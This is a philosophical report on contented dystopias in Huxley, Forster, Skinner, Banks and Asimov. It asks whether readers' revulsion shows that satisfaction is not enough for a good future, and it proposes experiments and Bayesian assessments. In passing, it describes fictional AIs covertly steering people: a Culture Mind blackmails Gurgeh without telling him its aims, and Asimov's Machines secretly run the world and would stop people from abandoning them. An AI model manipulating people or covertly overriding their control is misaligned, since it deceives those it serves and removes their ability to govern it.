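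Pearce also thinks Huxley imagined the wrong kind of happiness. In *False Happiness* he argues that our descendants' well-being won't resemble being drunk or stoned, and that it will colour ideas, kinds of selfhood and senses that nobody has yet imagined. In *Totalitarian* he disputes that happy people are docile. Rats and monkeys on SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, rise in the dominance hierarchy or leave it, and he expects people with improved serotonin systems to be less willing to submit to authority. He concedes that this argument isn't decisive, since humans are not rats and properly controlled human studies are lacking.

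Pearce gives a similar answer to Mond's claim that happy people can't produce great art. He writes in *Philistine* that the greatness of art depends on what its audience responds to, and that today's audiences respond to murder and despair because their own minds are often miserable. He thinks they would probably find the art of a much happier people vapid, but would be in no position to judge it because they are "unhappy pigs" themselves.

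Pearce is right that the novel is a bad test of his proposal. But he changes several things at once, just as Huxley did. The people in his future are inventive and independent as well as blissful, so a reader who likes that future may like it for those first two traits. Pearce can say that better moods would produce both. He would still have to say whether a future with the bliss but without the inventiveness or independence would be good.

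Pearce argues that once unpleasant experience has become impossible, the idea of things going wrong hardly applies, and he calls harms from which nobody ever suffers "ontological flights of fancy". By that reasoning, a contented dystopia is a contradiction in terms. Yet he also says that future scientists will need some painless equivalent of noticing that things have gone wrong, or their critical judgment will suffer. A scientist who publishes a false theory has failed at something, however it feels. Pearce could reply that the failure matters only because of its effects on somebody's experience, but that reply assumes the hedonism the novel was supposed to test.

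Charles McCormick makes a different complaint in *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, a response that Pearce hosts on his website. McCormick thinks it is too early to dismiss Huxley's dystopia as unrealistic, because genetic engineering goes to people who can afford it. He may well be right about who would benefit first, but that affects how likely universal bliss is, not whether it would be good.

### Adorno and the false choice

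Pearce objects that Huxley's citizens are not happy enough. In *Prisms* (1955), the German philosopher Theodor Adorno objected that Huxley makes readers choose between happiness and culture when they could have both.

Adorno agreed with Huxley that the happiness of the World State is bad. The state implants needs in its citizens and then satisfies them, and Adorno saw the resulting happiness as merely part of the social machinery. But he thought Huxley also condemned happiness itself. Huxley judges Lenina's pleasures worthless beside Shakespeare and concludes that a society which wants only happiness must go mad. This leaves readers to choose between a barbarous happiness and a higher culture that depends on misery.

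Adorno answered, "The alternative is false." He thought nothing in technology itself requires training children to be indifferent to death or keeping adults infantile. He blamed these things on domination, the power of some people over others and over their work. Factories that could abolish drudgery instead keep everyone busy. *Mirabile mondo nuovo!* (2025), an Italian article on Adorno and his colleague Max Horkheimer as readers of Huxley, describes them as redirecting Huxley's criticism from technology and progress to the domination that these can foster.

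Horkheimer, whom Adorno quotes at length, wrote that it is ridiculous to blame chewing gum for reducing people's interest in metaphysics. He objected to mass culture because it helps to keep people in a condition where they get too little and "what they get is bad", not because it makes life too secure.

Adorno also found a weakness in the Savage's love of suffering. The Savage once stood against a cliff in the burning sun with his arms stretched out, to learn what crucifixion felt like. When Bernard asks why, he says he felt he ought to, and also that he was unhappy. Adorno argued that if the Savage chose pain as a remedy for unhappiness, he can hardly object to soma as a better one.

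The argument weakens when Adorno turns to Lenina. She is annoyed when the Savage dislikes a silly film, and asks why he goes out of his way to spoil things. Adorno took her defensiveness as a sign that she suspects her happiness isn't happiness even by its own definition. He may be right about Lenina, but then she isn't a satisfied person, and we can imagine another Beta who shrugs and enjoys the film. To call this other woman's happiness false, Adorno must be able to tell true needs from false ones. He admitted that nobody can do so at present, and expected the difference to become obvious once scarcity and domination had gone. But someone trying to decide whether a particular comfortable society has got rid of domination already needs to be able to tell the difference.

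Huxley meant Lenina to seem vulgar, but Adorno found her seductive and remarked that if she stood for the whole World State, it "would lose its horror". In his reading, at least, much of the horror comes from the society around her.

### Walden Two and Pala

B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948) helps separate objections to conditioning from objections to other features of Huxley's world, because it keeps the conditioning and drops most of the rest. About a thousand people live in a rural American community that a psychologist called Frazier has designed. They have no castes and no soma. They work about four hours a day, earn extra credit for unpleasant jobs, and spend much of their free time on music and art. Adults join voluntarily and may leave. Young children learn self-control through exercises, such as standing in front of their soup for five minutes when they come in hungry. A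 small board of Planners runs the community without elections, and most members take little interest in what the Planners do.

In *The Measure of Man* (1954), the American critic Joseph Wood Krutch treated Walden Two as an ignoble utopia whose members had lost the power to choose for themselves. He also feared that the methods Frazier used kindly would work just as well for a dictator. Skinner replied that his critics' only objection to a place where people were secure, creative and happy was that somebody had planned it. He said they would have held up the same community as a model if they had found it in a remote part of the world and thought it had evolved naturally.

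Skinner's reply describes an experiment in which two groups of readers learn about the same happy village, but only one group is told that a psychologist designed it. A difference between the groups' reactions would fit Krutch's belief that design matters. But he would then need to explain how the villagers' history makes their present lives worse. His fear of dictators doesn't explain this, since it concerns what might happen to some other village.

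Some readers liked Walden Two enough to try it. One group started Twin Oaks in Virginia in 1967 and borrowed the novel's labour credits and Planners. Another started Los Horcones in Mexico in 1973. These communities show that a planned and contented society can attract people as well as repel them, though not how many people it attracts. They are weaker evidence that anyone wants conditioning, because the members of Twin Oaks soon lost interest in it and kept the shared work.

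Huxley's *Island* (1962) reuses many of the World State's methods in a society he admired. The people of Pala take a psychedelic drug called moksha-medicine, use trances to speed up learning, and practise contraception and artificial insemination. Adults stroke and feed babies while introducing them to people and animals, so that the babies learn to associate strangers with pleasure. Pala uses mynah birds trained to call out "Attention" in place of the World State's loudspeakers.

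The Palanese know what these methods are for. They take the drug to understand their lives better, whereas Lenina takes soma to stop thinking about hers. They also don't try to abolish grief. One of them, Susila, is mourning her husband, and her mother-in-law dies of cancer with the family around her. So Huxley evidently didn't object to drugs and early training as such. But he also gave Pala nearly everything else he approved of, including his religion, which means a reader who prefers it to the World State can't easily tell which improvement explains the preference.

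One scene in *Island* reads like an answer to Mond. Pala has a puppet version of *Oedipus* with a happy ending. When Farnaby tells a little girl that in his version Oedipus puts out his own eyes, she says this was silly, since all he had to do was stop being married to his mother. Mond would count her as proof that happy people can't understand tragedy, but Huxley seems to agree with her.

### The Culture

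Iain M. Banks's novels, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), describe the Culture, a rich interstellar society in which vastly intelligent computers called Minds run nearly everything. Its people don't use money or need to work. They live for centuries, change sex when they like, and have glands that release drugs on demand. Many readers say they would gladly move there, although a hostile critic could liken the Culture to the World State, with better drugs than soma.

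Banks's Culture lacks most of the confounds in *Brave New World*. Nobody stunts its citizens or teaches them to despise one another. They can vary their pleasures as they like, they can leave, and they know that the Minds are in charge. The Culture's popularity suggests that many readers will accept a good deal of rule by others if they find nothing else to object to. However, people who read a series of novels about the Culture are not a representative sample of the public, and Banks wrote mostly about spies, mercenaries and misfits, so his readers see little of ordinary contented life there.

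Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, admires Banks but wouldn't want the Culture as humanity's future. In his 2008 essay "Amputation of Destiny", he argued that the Minds are the real main characters of their civilization. They can do everything important better than humans can, so little depends on what humans do. He preferred to avoid making the first powerful AIs into people, so that humans wouldn't have to live alongside beings that outmatch them.

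Yudkowsky objects to the Culture more because humans are unimportant there than because they don't govern themselves. If the Minds handed over all political power, humans would still be second best at everything. His complaint still applies after all the repairs to the World State, since he doesn't accuse the Minds of cruelty or lies, or think the citizens are stupid. If he and a committed democrat both gave the Culture a low rating on a questionnaire, their answers would look the same despite their different reasons.

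Leaders of AI companies have cited the Culture with approval. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has named SpaceX's landing platforms after Banks's ships and called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, ended his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" with Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which Gurgeh, a Culture citizen, defeats the emperor of a brutal society at the game that decides who rules it. Amodei took the victory to show that the Culture's values can win even in a hostile society. He did not mention that one of the Culture's machines had blackmailed Gurgeh into going, without telling him that the machines wanted to bring down the empire. Readers who admire the Culture are therefore admiring a society that sometimes steers people covertly, although they may not have this in mind when they say they would like to live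 there.

### The nurse and the deluded man

Experimenters can change one feature of a story and keep the rest the same, which novelists rarely do. In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues (2017) did this with short descriptions of people who nearly always feel good, rarely feel bad, and are highly satisfied with their lives. One was Sarah, a nurse in a children's hospital. In one version she gives the sick children vitamins that taste like gummy bears, and in the other she poisons them with pesticide and likes to think about it as she falls asleep.

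The team asked 294 members of the public and 299 academics whether the person was happy, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read only one version gave the good person an average of 6.3 and the bad one 5.4. People who saw both versions side by side gave almost the same ratings as this group, and so did specialists in happiness research. In another study, with 203 people, the team asked half of them whether the person was "happy" and the other half whether the person "feels good". The good person scored higher on "happy" (6.6 against 5.9), but the two scored almost the same on "feels good" (6.60 against 6.57). So a reader who says that Huxley's citizens are not *truly* happy may still fully accept that they feel good.

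A test of contented dystopias could use the design of the last study in the series. Four hundred people read about lives that were bad either morally or in other ways, such as poverty or a terrible job. When the team said nothing about feelings, both kinds of badness made people much less likely to call the person happy. When the team added that the person felt good and was satisfied, poverty and bad jobs no longer made a significant difference (6.5 against 6.2), but immorality still made a large one (6.3 against 4.9). If readers of contented dystopias treat ignorance or lack of self-rule as these participants treated poverty, firmly telling them that everyone is satisfied should remove most of the objection, but if they treat it as participants treated immorality, the objection will remain.

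In *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, a draft reply, Kneer and Haybron (2023) point out that even the child-poisoners scored well above the middle of the scale, so most people did call them happy. They explain the gap differently, arguing that people think anyone so wicked must be suffering inside and refuse to believe a story that denies it. Phillips's team had tried to prevent this by excluding anyone who rejected a statement about the person's good feelings, which removed 95 of 279 people in the side-by-side version. Some were no doubt careless, but others may not have believed that Sarah sleeps well.

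The same suspicion threatens premise 3. A novelist can't exclude a third of the readers for doubting that Lenina is content.

Phillips's villains are also a poor match for Huxley's citizens, who are mostly victims of wrongdoing. People who are pleased with their lives because they are deceived about them make a better comparison. Daniel Haybron asked about such people in some early surveys, whose methods he called primitive in *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) describes one case, a man who thinks everything in his life is going well when it is going catastrophically badly. People said that he was happy but lacked well-being.

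In later, more systematic work, Haybron and Markus Kneer found that a person's inner state affected people's judgments far more than outer facts did, both about whether the person was "happy" and about whether they had a "good life" (Kneer and Haybron 2024, *Happiness and well-being*). Deception still lowered judgments of whether someone was "doing well" or had a "good life", while judgments of whether they were "happy" tended to follow only how the person felt. A bad character had a similar effect. Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, described people who wronged outsiders with their own society's approval, and a large majority of participants thought these people's lives much less good but no less happy.

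These results are a problem for strict hedonism, because most people evidently think that something besides feelings affects how good a life is. They are less of a problem for the claim that satisfaction is enough for a good future, because a deceived life can be less good than an honest one and still be good, and inner states had by far the larger effect on people's judgments. None of these experiments tested views about a whole society.

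### Four towns

A better experiment would describe a society, keep everyone in it satisfied, and vary only whether its people know the truth and whether they govern themselves. Imagine an island town of fifty thousand people. They are healthy, well educated and equal, and their parents brought them up kindly. They do useful work and have interesting friends. Independent doctors who visit every year confirm that nearly everyone enjoys life and is pleased with it, and nothing threatens to end this. Each reader sees one of four versions of the town:

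| | Residents know their town's real history | Residents believe a false history |
|---|---|---|
| **An elected assembly decides** | Town A | Town B |
| **An unelected council decides, and residents know it** | Town C | Town D |

The founders of towns B and D invented heroic origins for them and died long ago, so nobody alive is lying. That stops readers from condemning a liar when they mean to judge the residents' ignorance. The council in towns C and D is competent and kind, and makes the same decisions as the assembly in the other two. Otherwise readers might object to bad government rather than the lack of self-rule.

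The researchers should ask readers separate questions about whether the residents' lives go well, whether anyone has wronged them, and whether it would be good for the town to go on like this for ever. They should also ask whether readers believe the residents are as satisfied as the description says. They should not exclude readers who doubt this, because it is useful to know whether people doubt the satisfaction more when the council is in charge.

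If readers like town A and dislike the other three about equally, either defect is enough to spoil a town. If only B and D score badly, readers mind the false history and don't much care who decides. If D scores far worse than we would expect from B and C, the two defects make each other worse. About 350 readers would usually be enough to detect an effect of either feature half as large as the effect of morality that Phillips's team found in their first study. Detecting an interaction of that size between the two features would take about four times as many readers.

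A fifth version would test covert steering. Residents vote for their assembly, as in town A, but the council secretly changes the results. Comparing this town with town C, where the council rules openly, would show how much the concealment matters beyond the lack of self-rule.

If all five towns score well, most of the recoil from *Brave New World* probably came from its bottled embryos, castes, electric shocks and silly games, or from doubts about whether its people were really satisfied. Low scores would be harder to dismiss than Russell's disgust, because the towns have none of those features, but a critic could still question the readers' judgment.

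## Can a reaction to a novel be evidence about what is good?

Premise 4 of the argument from contented dystopias is that readers' judgments are evidence about value. Someone could question this even if readers liked only town A, where people know their own history and govern themselves, because large majorities have recoiled from harmless things, including marriages between people of different races. Nobody seems to have run the town experiment, so for now the judgments are mostly reactions to novels.

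A reaction is evidence for a claim if people are more likely to have it when the claim is true than when it is false. The evidence can be weak, like the sound of a smoke alarm that toast often sets off.

### Novels and short cases

Philosophers usually test theories of value on cases that take a page or less to describe, such as Nozick's experience machine. De Smedt and De Cruz argue in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* (2015) that novels can do some of this testing better. Both short cases and novels rely on imagining what would follow if something were different. But a novel can also transport its readers, absorbing them so fully that they feel part of the action.

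Detail matters because people imagining a distant event tend to focus on its main features, and so overestimate how good or bad it would be. Someone who hears only that everyone in a society takes a drug to stay happy may picture a ward full of addicts. Huxley's readers also learn about Henry Foster's job, his helicopter and his regular games of Obstacle Golf.

The order in which short cases are presented can also affect how people judge them. De Smedt and De Cruz describe experiments in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked philosophers about ways of killing one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Despite their training, philosophers who read about pushing or dropping someone in the trolley's path before they read about diverting it with a switch were more likely to call the actions morally equivalent. The order of a novel's chapters can presumably sway readers without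 that training too. *Brave New World* begins with a tour of the hatchery, then describes nurses giving babies electric shocks, and only later shows people enjoying an evening out. A reader who started with the evening out might judge the society more kindly.

A novelist also chooses whose perspective readers get. In one study that De Smedt and De Cruz cite, fiction made people more empathetic over time only if they felt transported and identified strongly with the main characters. Because Huxley mostly follows misfits, his readers learn what it is like to be miserable in the World State, but little about what it is like to be the good-natured Benito Hoover. Short thought experiments also differ from one another in perspective. Binini, Huemer and Molinari, in *A Game of Perspectives*, treat thought experiments as fictional narratives and examine the role of perspective in them. Nozick asks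 readers what they themselves would do, which makes them imagine a life from the inside, while Huxley's readers watch other people's lives.

The endings also give readers each author's verdict along with the facts of the story, since Huxley's Savage hangs himself and Forster's Machine collapses. Readers may also come to believe some of a story's invented facts. In another experiment that De Smedt and De Cruz mention, people who had read made-up information in a story said they had known it all along. A reader of Huxley could similarly become convinced that happy people can't write tragedies, only because the character Mustapha Mond says so.

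Elgin (1993), in *Understanding*, argues that scientific experiments and works of art both highlight some of their own features so that people can examine them. The Michelson–Morley experiment highlights the constancy of the speed of light, and a Jackson Pollock painting highlights the viscosity of paint. On this view, *Brave New World* adds to our understanding by drawing attention to a possibility most people had not thought about, that a ruler can make people content by changing what they want. But her account also allows that a story can make a feature vivid without showing how bad it is.

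Milligan (2019), in *Thought Experiments and Novels*, suggests comparing thought experiments and novels by how each fails. When used to judge a society, a short case usually fails because it leaves out something that would have changed the reader's mind, while a novel is more likely to fail because it includes too much. The obvious remedy is to use both and see whether the reaction stays the same. Schwitzgebel, who also writes science fiction, told De Smedt and De Cruz that emotional engagement is often exactly what one wants on moral questions, but that "sometimes" one needs to be "colder in one's evaluations."

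### Readers who don't believe in the happiness

Readers will accept dragons and faster-than-light travel in a novel, but if the narrator says that a mother did right to kill her baby because it was a girl, most readers conclude that the narrator is wicked rather than imagine a world in which killing girls is right. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. In "The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance" (2000), Tamar Gendler argued that such readers are mostly unwilling, not unable, to imagine what the author asks. As evidence that impossibility alone doesn't stop people, she told a story in which God makes it false that seven and five add up to twelve, which readers can follow well enough. She thought readers resist the moral claim because they suspect that the author wants them to believe it about the real world too.

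This helps explain why readers might refuse to believe that an Epsilon is content. Real slaveholders said their slaves were happy, and dictators have filmed their smiling citizens. Sensible people learn to distrust such reports, and may feel that accepting one even in a novel would concede something to the people who make them in earnest. This distrust is a good habit, but it misleads readers about Fifi Bradlaugh's "rich and living peace", because Huxley's narrator vouches for that peace.

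Readers also resist stipulations that have no moral content. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave first-year students in New Zealand several versions of the experience machine thought experiment and asked them to explain their choices. Some overlooked the stipulation that life in the machine would seem unpredictable and surprising to the person living it, so they rejected a duller machine than the one described.

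Resistance of this kind weakens the argument from contented dystopias, because a reader who privately thinks Lenina is wretched isn't judging a society of satisfied people. It doesn't show that the argument's conclusion is wrong.

Resistance is not always a mistake, though. A philosopher can stipulate that everyone is satisfied, but a novelist has to show it, and readers may then weigh what they are shown as evidence, including Lenina's tears and her soma. Human beings may also be unable to stay content without some control over their lives, in which case the doubters have noticed a fact about psychology. A defender of the sufficiency claim could welcome that fact, since it would mean the satisfied futures worth worrying about can't happen.

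### Kass and Nussbaum on disgust

The best-known defence of trusting revulsion comes from Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist who wrote after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep raised the prospect of human cloning. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept things that once repelled them. But he holds that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which reason can't fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can fully justify the horror of incest between a father and a consenting adult daughter, or of eating human flesh. In his view, people who can't are not wrong to be horrified. He concludes that widespread horror is *prima facie* evidence of a violation, which stands unless rebutted, and that the whole burden of argument falls on those who want to dismiss it.

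Part of this is hard to deny. Econlib (2009) published a response to Kass by a writer who is also an ethical intuitionist and thinks that moral theories should begin with simple concrete cases. Every theory of value has to start somewhere. A hedonist who rejects all unargued judgments has to reject the judgment that pleasure is good along with the rest. (Some hedonists reply that this one is special, because anybody in pleasure can directly feel that it is good. That may be so, but feeling that pleasure is good is not the same as feeling that nothing else is.)

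Kass's examples support his argument less than they seem to. He includes rape and murder, but people can easily say what is wrong with those, and would condemn a murder that did not disgust them. His case rests on examples such as consensual incest, where the harm is harder to find and people's condemnation depends more on disgust. Even there, he needs some way to tell wise repugnance from foolish repugnance. He goes on to offer reasons against cloning, concerning sex, identity and the relation between parents and children, and readers can judge those reasons themselves.

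His essay also cites *Brave New World*, warning that cloning puts humanity on a road that leads "at best" to the novel's "dehumanized rationality". Many people's disgust at cloning probably comes partly from reading Huxley or hearing about him, so it can't provide much independent support for their disgust at the society he describes.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the fullest case against Kass in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She argued that disgust is basically a fear of contamination by bodily waste, corpses and other reminders that people are animals and will die. Disgust follows associations more than real dangers. In the psychologist Paul Rozin's experiments, people refused juice that a sterilised cockroach had touched, even though they knew it was safe. People also project disgust onto groups they want to keep down, and Nussbaum traced how they had described Jews,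 women, gay men and the lower castes as slimy, smelly or infectious. She thought indignation was a much better guide, because an indignant person believes that someone has done harm, and other people can check whether this is true.

In Huxley's novel, the Savage thinks of maggots when a crowd of identical Delta children gathers round Linda's deathbed, and again when he meets the adult Deltas who work at the hospital. A reader who shares his disgust is reacting to low-caste workers as though they were vermin, which is very nearly what Nussbaum warned against. The embryos in bottles and the rows of twins probably provoke disgust in the same narrow sense.

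But revulsion, as this report uses the word, covers more than disgust. Byerley's "How horrible!" has nothing to do with contamination, since Asimov's world is clean and its people are much like us. Pity for an Epsilon and anger at the Controllers aren't disgust either. Nussbaum's argument gives good grounds for ignoring part of the reaction to Huxley, but hardly any for ignoring the reaction to Asimov. Some of Kass's critics go further than she does. BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* sums up their position as saying that policy should rest on rationality, not on evolved responses to things like spiders. But evolution also gave people their liking for pleasure, so an evolved origin can't by itself discredit a reaction.

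### Explaining the recoil away

A debunking argument is meant to undermine a judgment by citing a cause that would have produced the judgment whether or not it was true. Russell offered one of several such arguments when he blamed part of his disgust on an illusion of freedom.

Readers may recoil from these societies because they are unfamiliar. Several of the boys who tour Huxley's hatchery blush when the Director asks them what "parent" means. Forster's Vashti finds the surface of the earth disagreeable, and Huxley's Lenina is appalled by the Reservation. They recoil from things close to our way of life with as much conviction as we recoil from theirs. If their upbringing can produce that reaction, ours could have produced our own. Deliberate training doesn't set them apart from us, since, as Russell pointed out, parents and teachers also train children on purpose. A better test would be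 to ask people who have lived in both kinds of society. The only such people in Brave New World are Linda, who spends twenty years longing for London, and her son, who can't bear it.

Kass would say that familiarity can mislead in the other direction as well. He quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, who says that man gets used to everything, "the beast!" In 1972 Kass argued that making babies without sex would weaken the case for monogamous marriage, and test-tube babies have since become ordinary. Most people would say they got over a prejudice, while Kass thinks they lost the ability to see what is at stake. The fact that people got used to the practice doesn't settle which explanation is right.

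Status quo bias is closely related to familiarity. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define it as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and under 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. About 58 per cent of the customers with unreliable service also chose to keep theirs, and under 6 per cent chose the more reliable service that the first group had.

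The philosopher Felipe De Brigard looked for the same bias in reactions to Nozick's machine. In his scenario, as described in The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you'd like to be unplugged. If people care about reality above all, they should say yes. When De Brigard added that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine. In a similar test by Basil Smith, with a more varied group, the figure was 71 per cent. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still holds that status quo bias and aversion to risk may explain why people refuse Nozick's offer.

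His title overstates the result. Although 59 per cent stayed, 41 per cent were ready to give up everything they had ever known for a reality they had heard almost nothing about. Smith also objected that people who unplug lose their relationships, and wanting to keep one's friends is hardly a bias.

Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. In 2012, he gave 79 students Nozick's original experience machine case, and 66 preferred reality. The year before, he had asked other students whether a stranger called Boris should connect to such a machine. One version said that Boris had already unknowingly spent half his life in one, so neither choice would simply continue his old life. Given this detail, about 60 per cent thought he should connect, compared with 48 per cent without it. Weijers concluded that a relatively unbiased case gives no strong evidence for or against the view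 that only experiences matter to how well a life goes, whereas Nozick's original case had seemed to be strong evidence against it.

Choosing for Boris also addresses the third debunking argument, that readers judge the inhabitants of a strange society by their own desires. A reader who loves Shakespeare may shudder at an evening of feelies. The reader can correct for this by asking whether the evening is good for Lenina, who likes feelies. But the correction goes too far if we judge every life entirely by the desires of the person living it, because we then assume that a satisfied life goes well, which is part of what the stories were supposed to test.

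### The reversal test

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect status quo bias. They applied it to people who think it would be bad to make everyone more intelligent, most of whom would also think it bad to make everyone less intelligent. The test works on anything that varies by degrees, so we can apply it to the exchange of freedom for contentment.

1. Ask whether a little more contentment for a little less freedom would be good. Suppose an agency could choose each young person's first job slightly better than they could themselves, and this would raise average life satisfaction from 7 to 7.2 out of 10. Many people would say no.
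2. Ask about a change in the opposite direction. Suppose the government stopped making people save for retirement. They would have one more choice, some would regret what they did with it, and average satisfaction would fall to 6.8.
3. If this is also unwelcome, ask why. Anyone who rejects both changes is claiming that the present balance is better than the balances on either side of it.

The claim might be true, but it needs a reason. As Bostrom and Ord point out, a quantity with many possible values usually has only a few local optima, points from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. It would be a coincidence if we were living at one of them.

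Mond passes the test easily, since he would welcome the job agency. The Savage also passes easily, since he would abolish the pensions and probably the doctors. The test is difficult only for people who dislike the World State and think their own country has the balance about right.

Those people could reply in several ways. One reply is that if contentment and freedom are both good, and each matters less the more of it one already has, the best balance will lie somewhere in the middle. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the best balance should be ours. Bostrom and Ord consider the argument that evolution might have tuned a human trait, such as heart size, to its best value. The political equivalent would be that voters have adjusted their laws over many elections until the balance suited them. That is more plausible than it sounds, because voters are guided by their own well-being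 and evolution isn't. Yet democracies have settled on quite different balances, and if the citizens of each one prefer their own, their preferences look rather like those of the electricity customers.

Another reply is that the change itself would be difficult. Bostrom and Ord's example is the metric system, which may be better than American measures without being worth the trouble of switching. Moving to a World State would presumably cause great misery among people brought up to want something else. But this misery would fall on the generation that makes the change, while the benefits would continue. It is a reason not to make the change, but it doesn't explain why a World State would be bad for people born in it.

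Someone could also appeal to the risk that a people that gives up some control over its government may struggle to regain it, and will have fewer ways to correct mistakes. This is the strongest reply for practical purposes, but it doesn't help the argument from contented dystopias, because the claim that satisfaction is enough for a good future is already limited to satisfaction that lasts.

*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) defends some status quo bias, arguing that the fact that something valuable already exists can give us reason to favour it over a replacement. Nebel's opening example is New Coke, which did better than the old drink in blind tastings but failed because customers objected to losing the original. By this reasoning, we have a special reason not to trade away our elections and theatres. But the inhabitants of a valuable World State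 would have the same kind of reason to keep what they had, and settlers who founded one on an empty planet would not be destroying anything.

Kass has faced questions of this kind. A friend asked what he would think if humans naturally reproduced without sex and inventors were now proposing to introduce it. Kass answered that there could have been no human life without sexual reproduction, because sexuality gives animals a richer relation to the world. Right or wrong, that answer gives a reason for thinking the present arrangement is best. The President's Council on Bioethics did less well in a report with a foreword by Kass. The Council worried about the effects of much longer lives, asked whether people should therefore want shorter ones, and answered no. It then dropped the subject, as Bostrom and Ord complain.

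Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with transition costs. They imagine a poison in the water supply that damages everyone's brain, and a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison disappears, leaving people cleverer than ever. It would be absurd to put the poison back, so the treatment would have been a good idea even without the poison.

A similar story about freedom may turn out differently. Suppose volcanic dust makes everyone gloomy for thirty years, and the citizens let a board assign their jobs and homes because having fewer decisions cheers them up enough to offset the gloom. When the dust clears, they can keep the board and be happier than before, or abolish it and return to their old mood. Many people would abolish it. That preference can't be a simple attachment to the status quo, because by then the board is the status quo. The parallel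 is imperfect, since the dust changes only people's moods while the board also changes their freedom, and readers imagining the choice might still be influenced by the lives they are used to. But anyone who would abolish the board has a better answer to the charge of bias than someone who merely dislikes change.

The simple reversal test is also less conclusive about Huxley's world than about the job agency. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best value. A reader can accept the agency, and several further steps in the same direction, and still think the World State went far past the best point.

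### What one reader's disgust is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how these doubts affect the argument. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose we start undecided, with a probability of 0.5 that satisfaction is insufficient for a good future. If it is insufficient, a reader has a 0.9 chance of recoiling from *Brave New World*. If it suffices, the chance is still 0.7, because the castes and the cruelty repel people anyway. Then one reader recoils. The new probability that satisfaction is insufficient is

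(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.56.

The reader's disgust has barely changed our estimate. Now suppose a story leaves out the castes and the cruelty. Fewer people recoil from it whichever view is true, and we guess that the chances of recoiling under the two views are 0.8 and 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.73. The milder story provides better evidence because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, not on how strongly or how often people recoil.

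| | Chance of recoil if satisfaction is insufficient | Chance of recoil if it suffices | Probability it is insufficient, after one reader recoils | The same, after one reader does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brave New World* | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| A story without the confounds | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

With these numbers, one reader who is untroubled by *Brave New World* should, surprisingly, change our view much more than one who is disgusted by it (last column), because nearly everyone would be disgusted anyway. So it is more important to know how many people agree with the forum writer who called the World State nearly perfect, and whether those people read the book carefully.

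We can assess debunking arguments with the same calculation. If status quo bias would make six in ten readers recoil from the better story even if satisfaction were enough, 0.6 replaces 0.3. The probability that satisfaction is not enough then falls from 0.73 to about 0.57, roughly the same as for Huxley's original story, with its castes and cruelty.

Readers of *Brave New World* do not react independently, because they all read about the same electric shocks, so combining their reactions adds less evidence than it otherwise would. If ten readers recoiled independently, the probability that satisfaction is not enough would rise from 0.5 to about 0.93. With twenty it would pass 0.99. But suppose, at the extreme, that either all readers recoil or none do, with a 0.9 chance that all recoil if satisfaction is not enough, and a 0.7 chance that Huxley's details are nasty enough to repel them all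 even if it is. Then once one reader has recoiled, we know that the others will too, and a thousand of them leave the probability at 0.56.

Real readers fall somewhere between these extremes. They differ in temperament and upbringing, so a large survey would average out individual quirks and show fairly precisely what share of readers recoil. To use that share as evidence, we would still have to compare it with the shares we'd expect if satisfaction were enough and if it were not, and those would be guesses.

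Reactions to different stories are better evidence than more reactions to the same story, provided that the stories don't all have the same faults. Forster left out the bottles and Asimov left out the surgery, so anyone who recoils from both their societies, and from Huxley's, can't be reacting only to the bottles or only to the surgery. Even these reactions aren't fully independent, because the stories share a literary tradition and many readers. Orwell, for example, reviewed Zamyatin and exchanged views with Huxley, who had briefly taught him French at Eton.

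## If satisfaction is not enough, what is missing?

Someone who recoils from Huxley's World State, Forster's Machine and Asimov's Machines may suspect that all three societies lack the same thing. The candidates writers have proposed are contact with the truth, self-determination, developed abilities, desires that nobody manufactured, and human dignity. The World State lacks all of these, so it can't help us choose between them. A better test is to apply each explanation to three people in different situations.

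One contented citizen is the Epsilon lift operator in *Brave New World*, who goes into raptures at the sunlight on the roof. Another is Vashti, in a version of Forster's story where the Machine never breaks down. We have to invent the third, because *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) doesn't follow an ordinary citizen. It describes Capital City, a new city in the Nigerian uplands, whose region has wiped out the tsetse fly and turned deserts into gardens. Our third citizen is a surveyor who has moved there. She is healthy, enjoys her work, and agrees with Lincoln Ngoma, who governs the region, that the Machine is "just a convenience" people could do without. But if Susan Calvin is right, the Machines would stop anyone who tried to do without them.

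### Truth

The surveyor is badly wrong about who runs her world, but she knows a great deal about soil, rainfall and her friends. Everybody is ignorant of countless things without being worse off, so anyone who thinks she lacks something must say that some truths matter more than others. Truths about what directs her own life are a sensible choice. But telling her would not fix everything. Byerley becomes horrified when he learns the truth at the end of the story.

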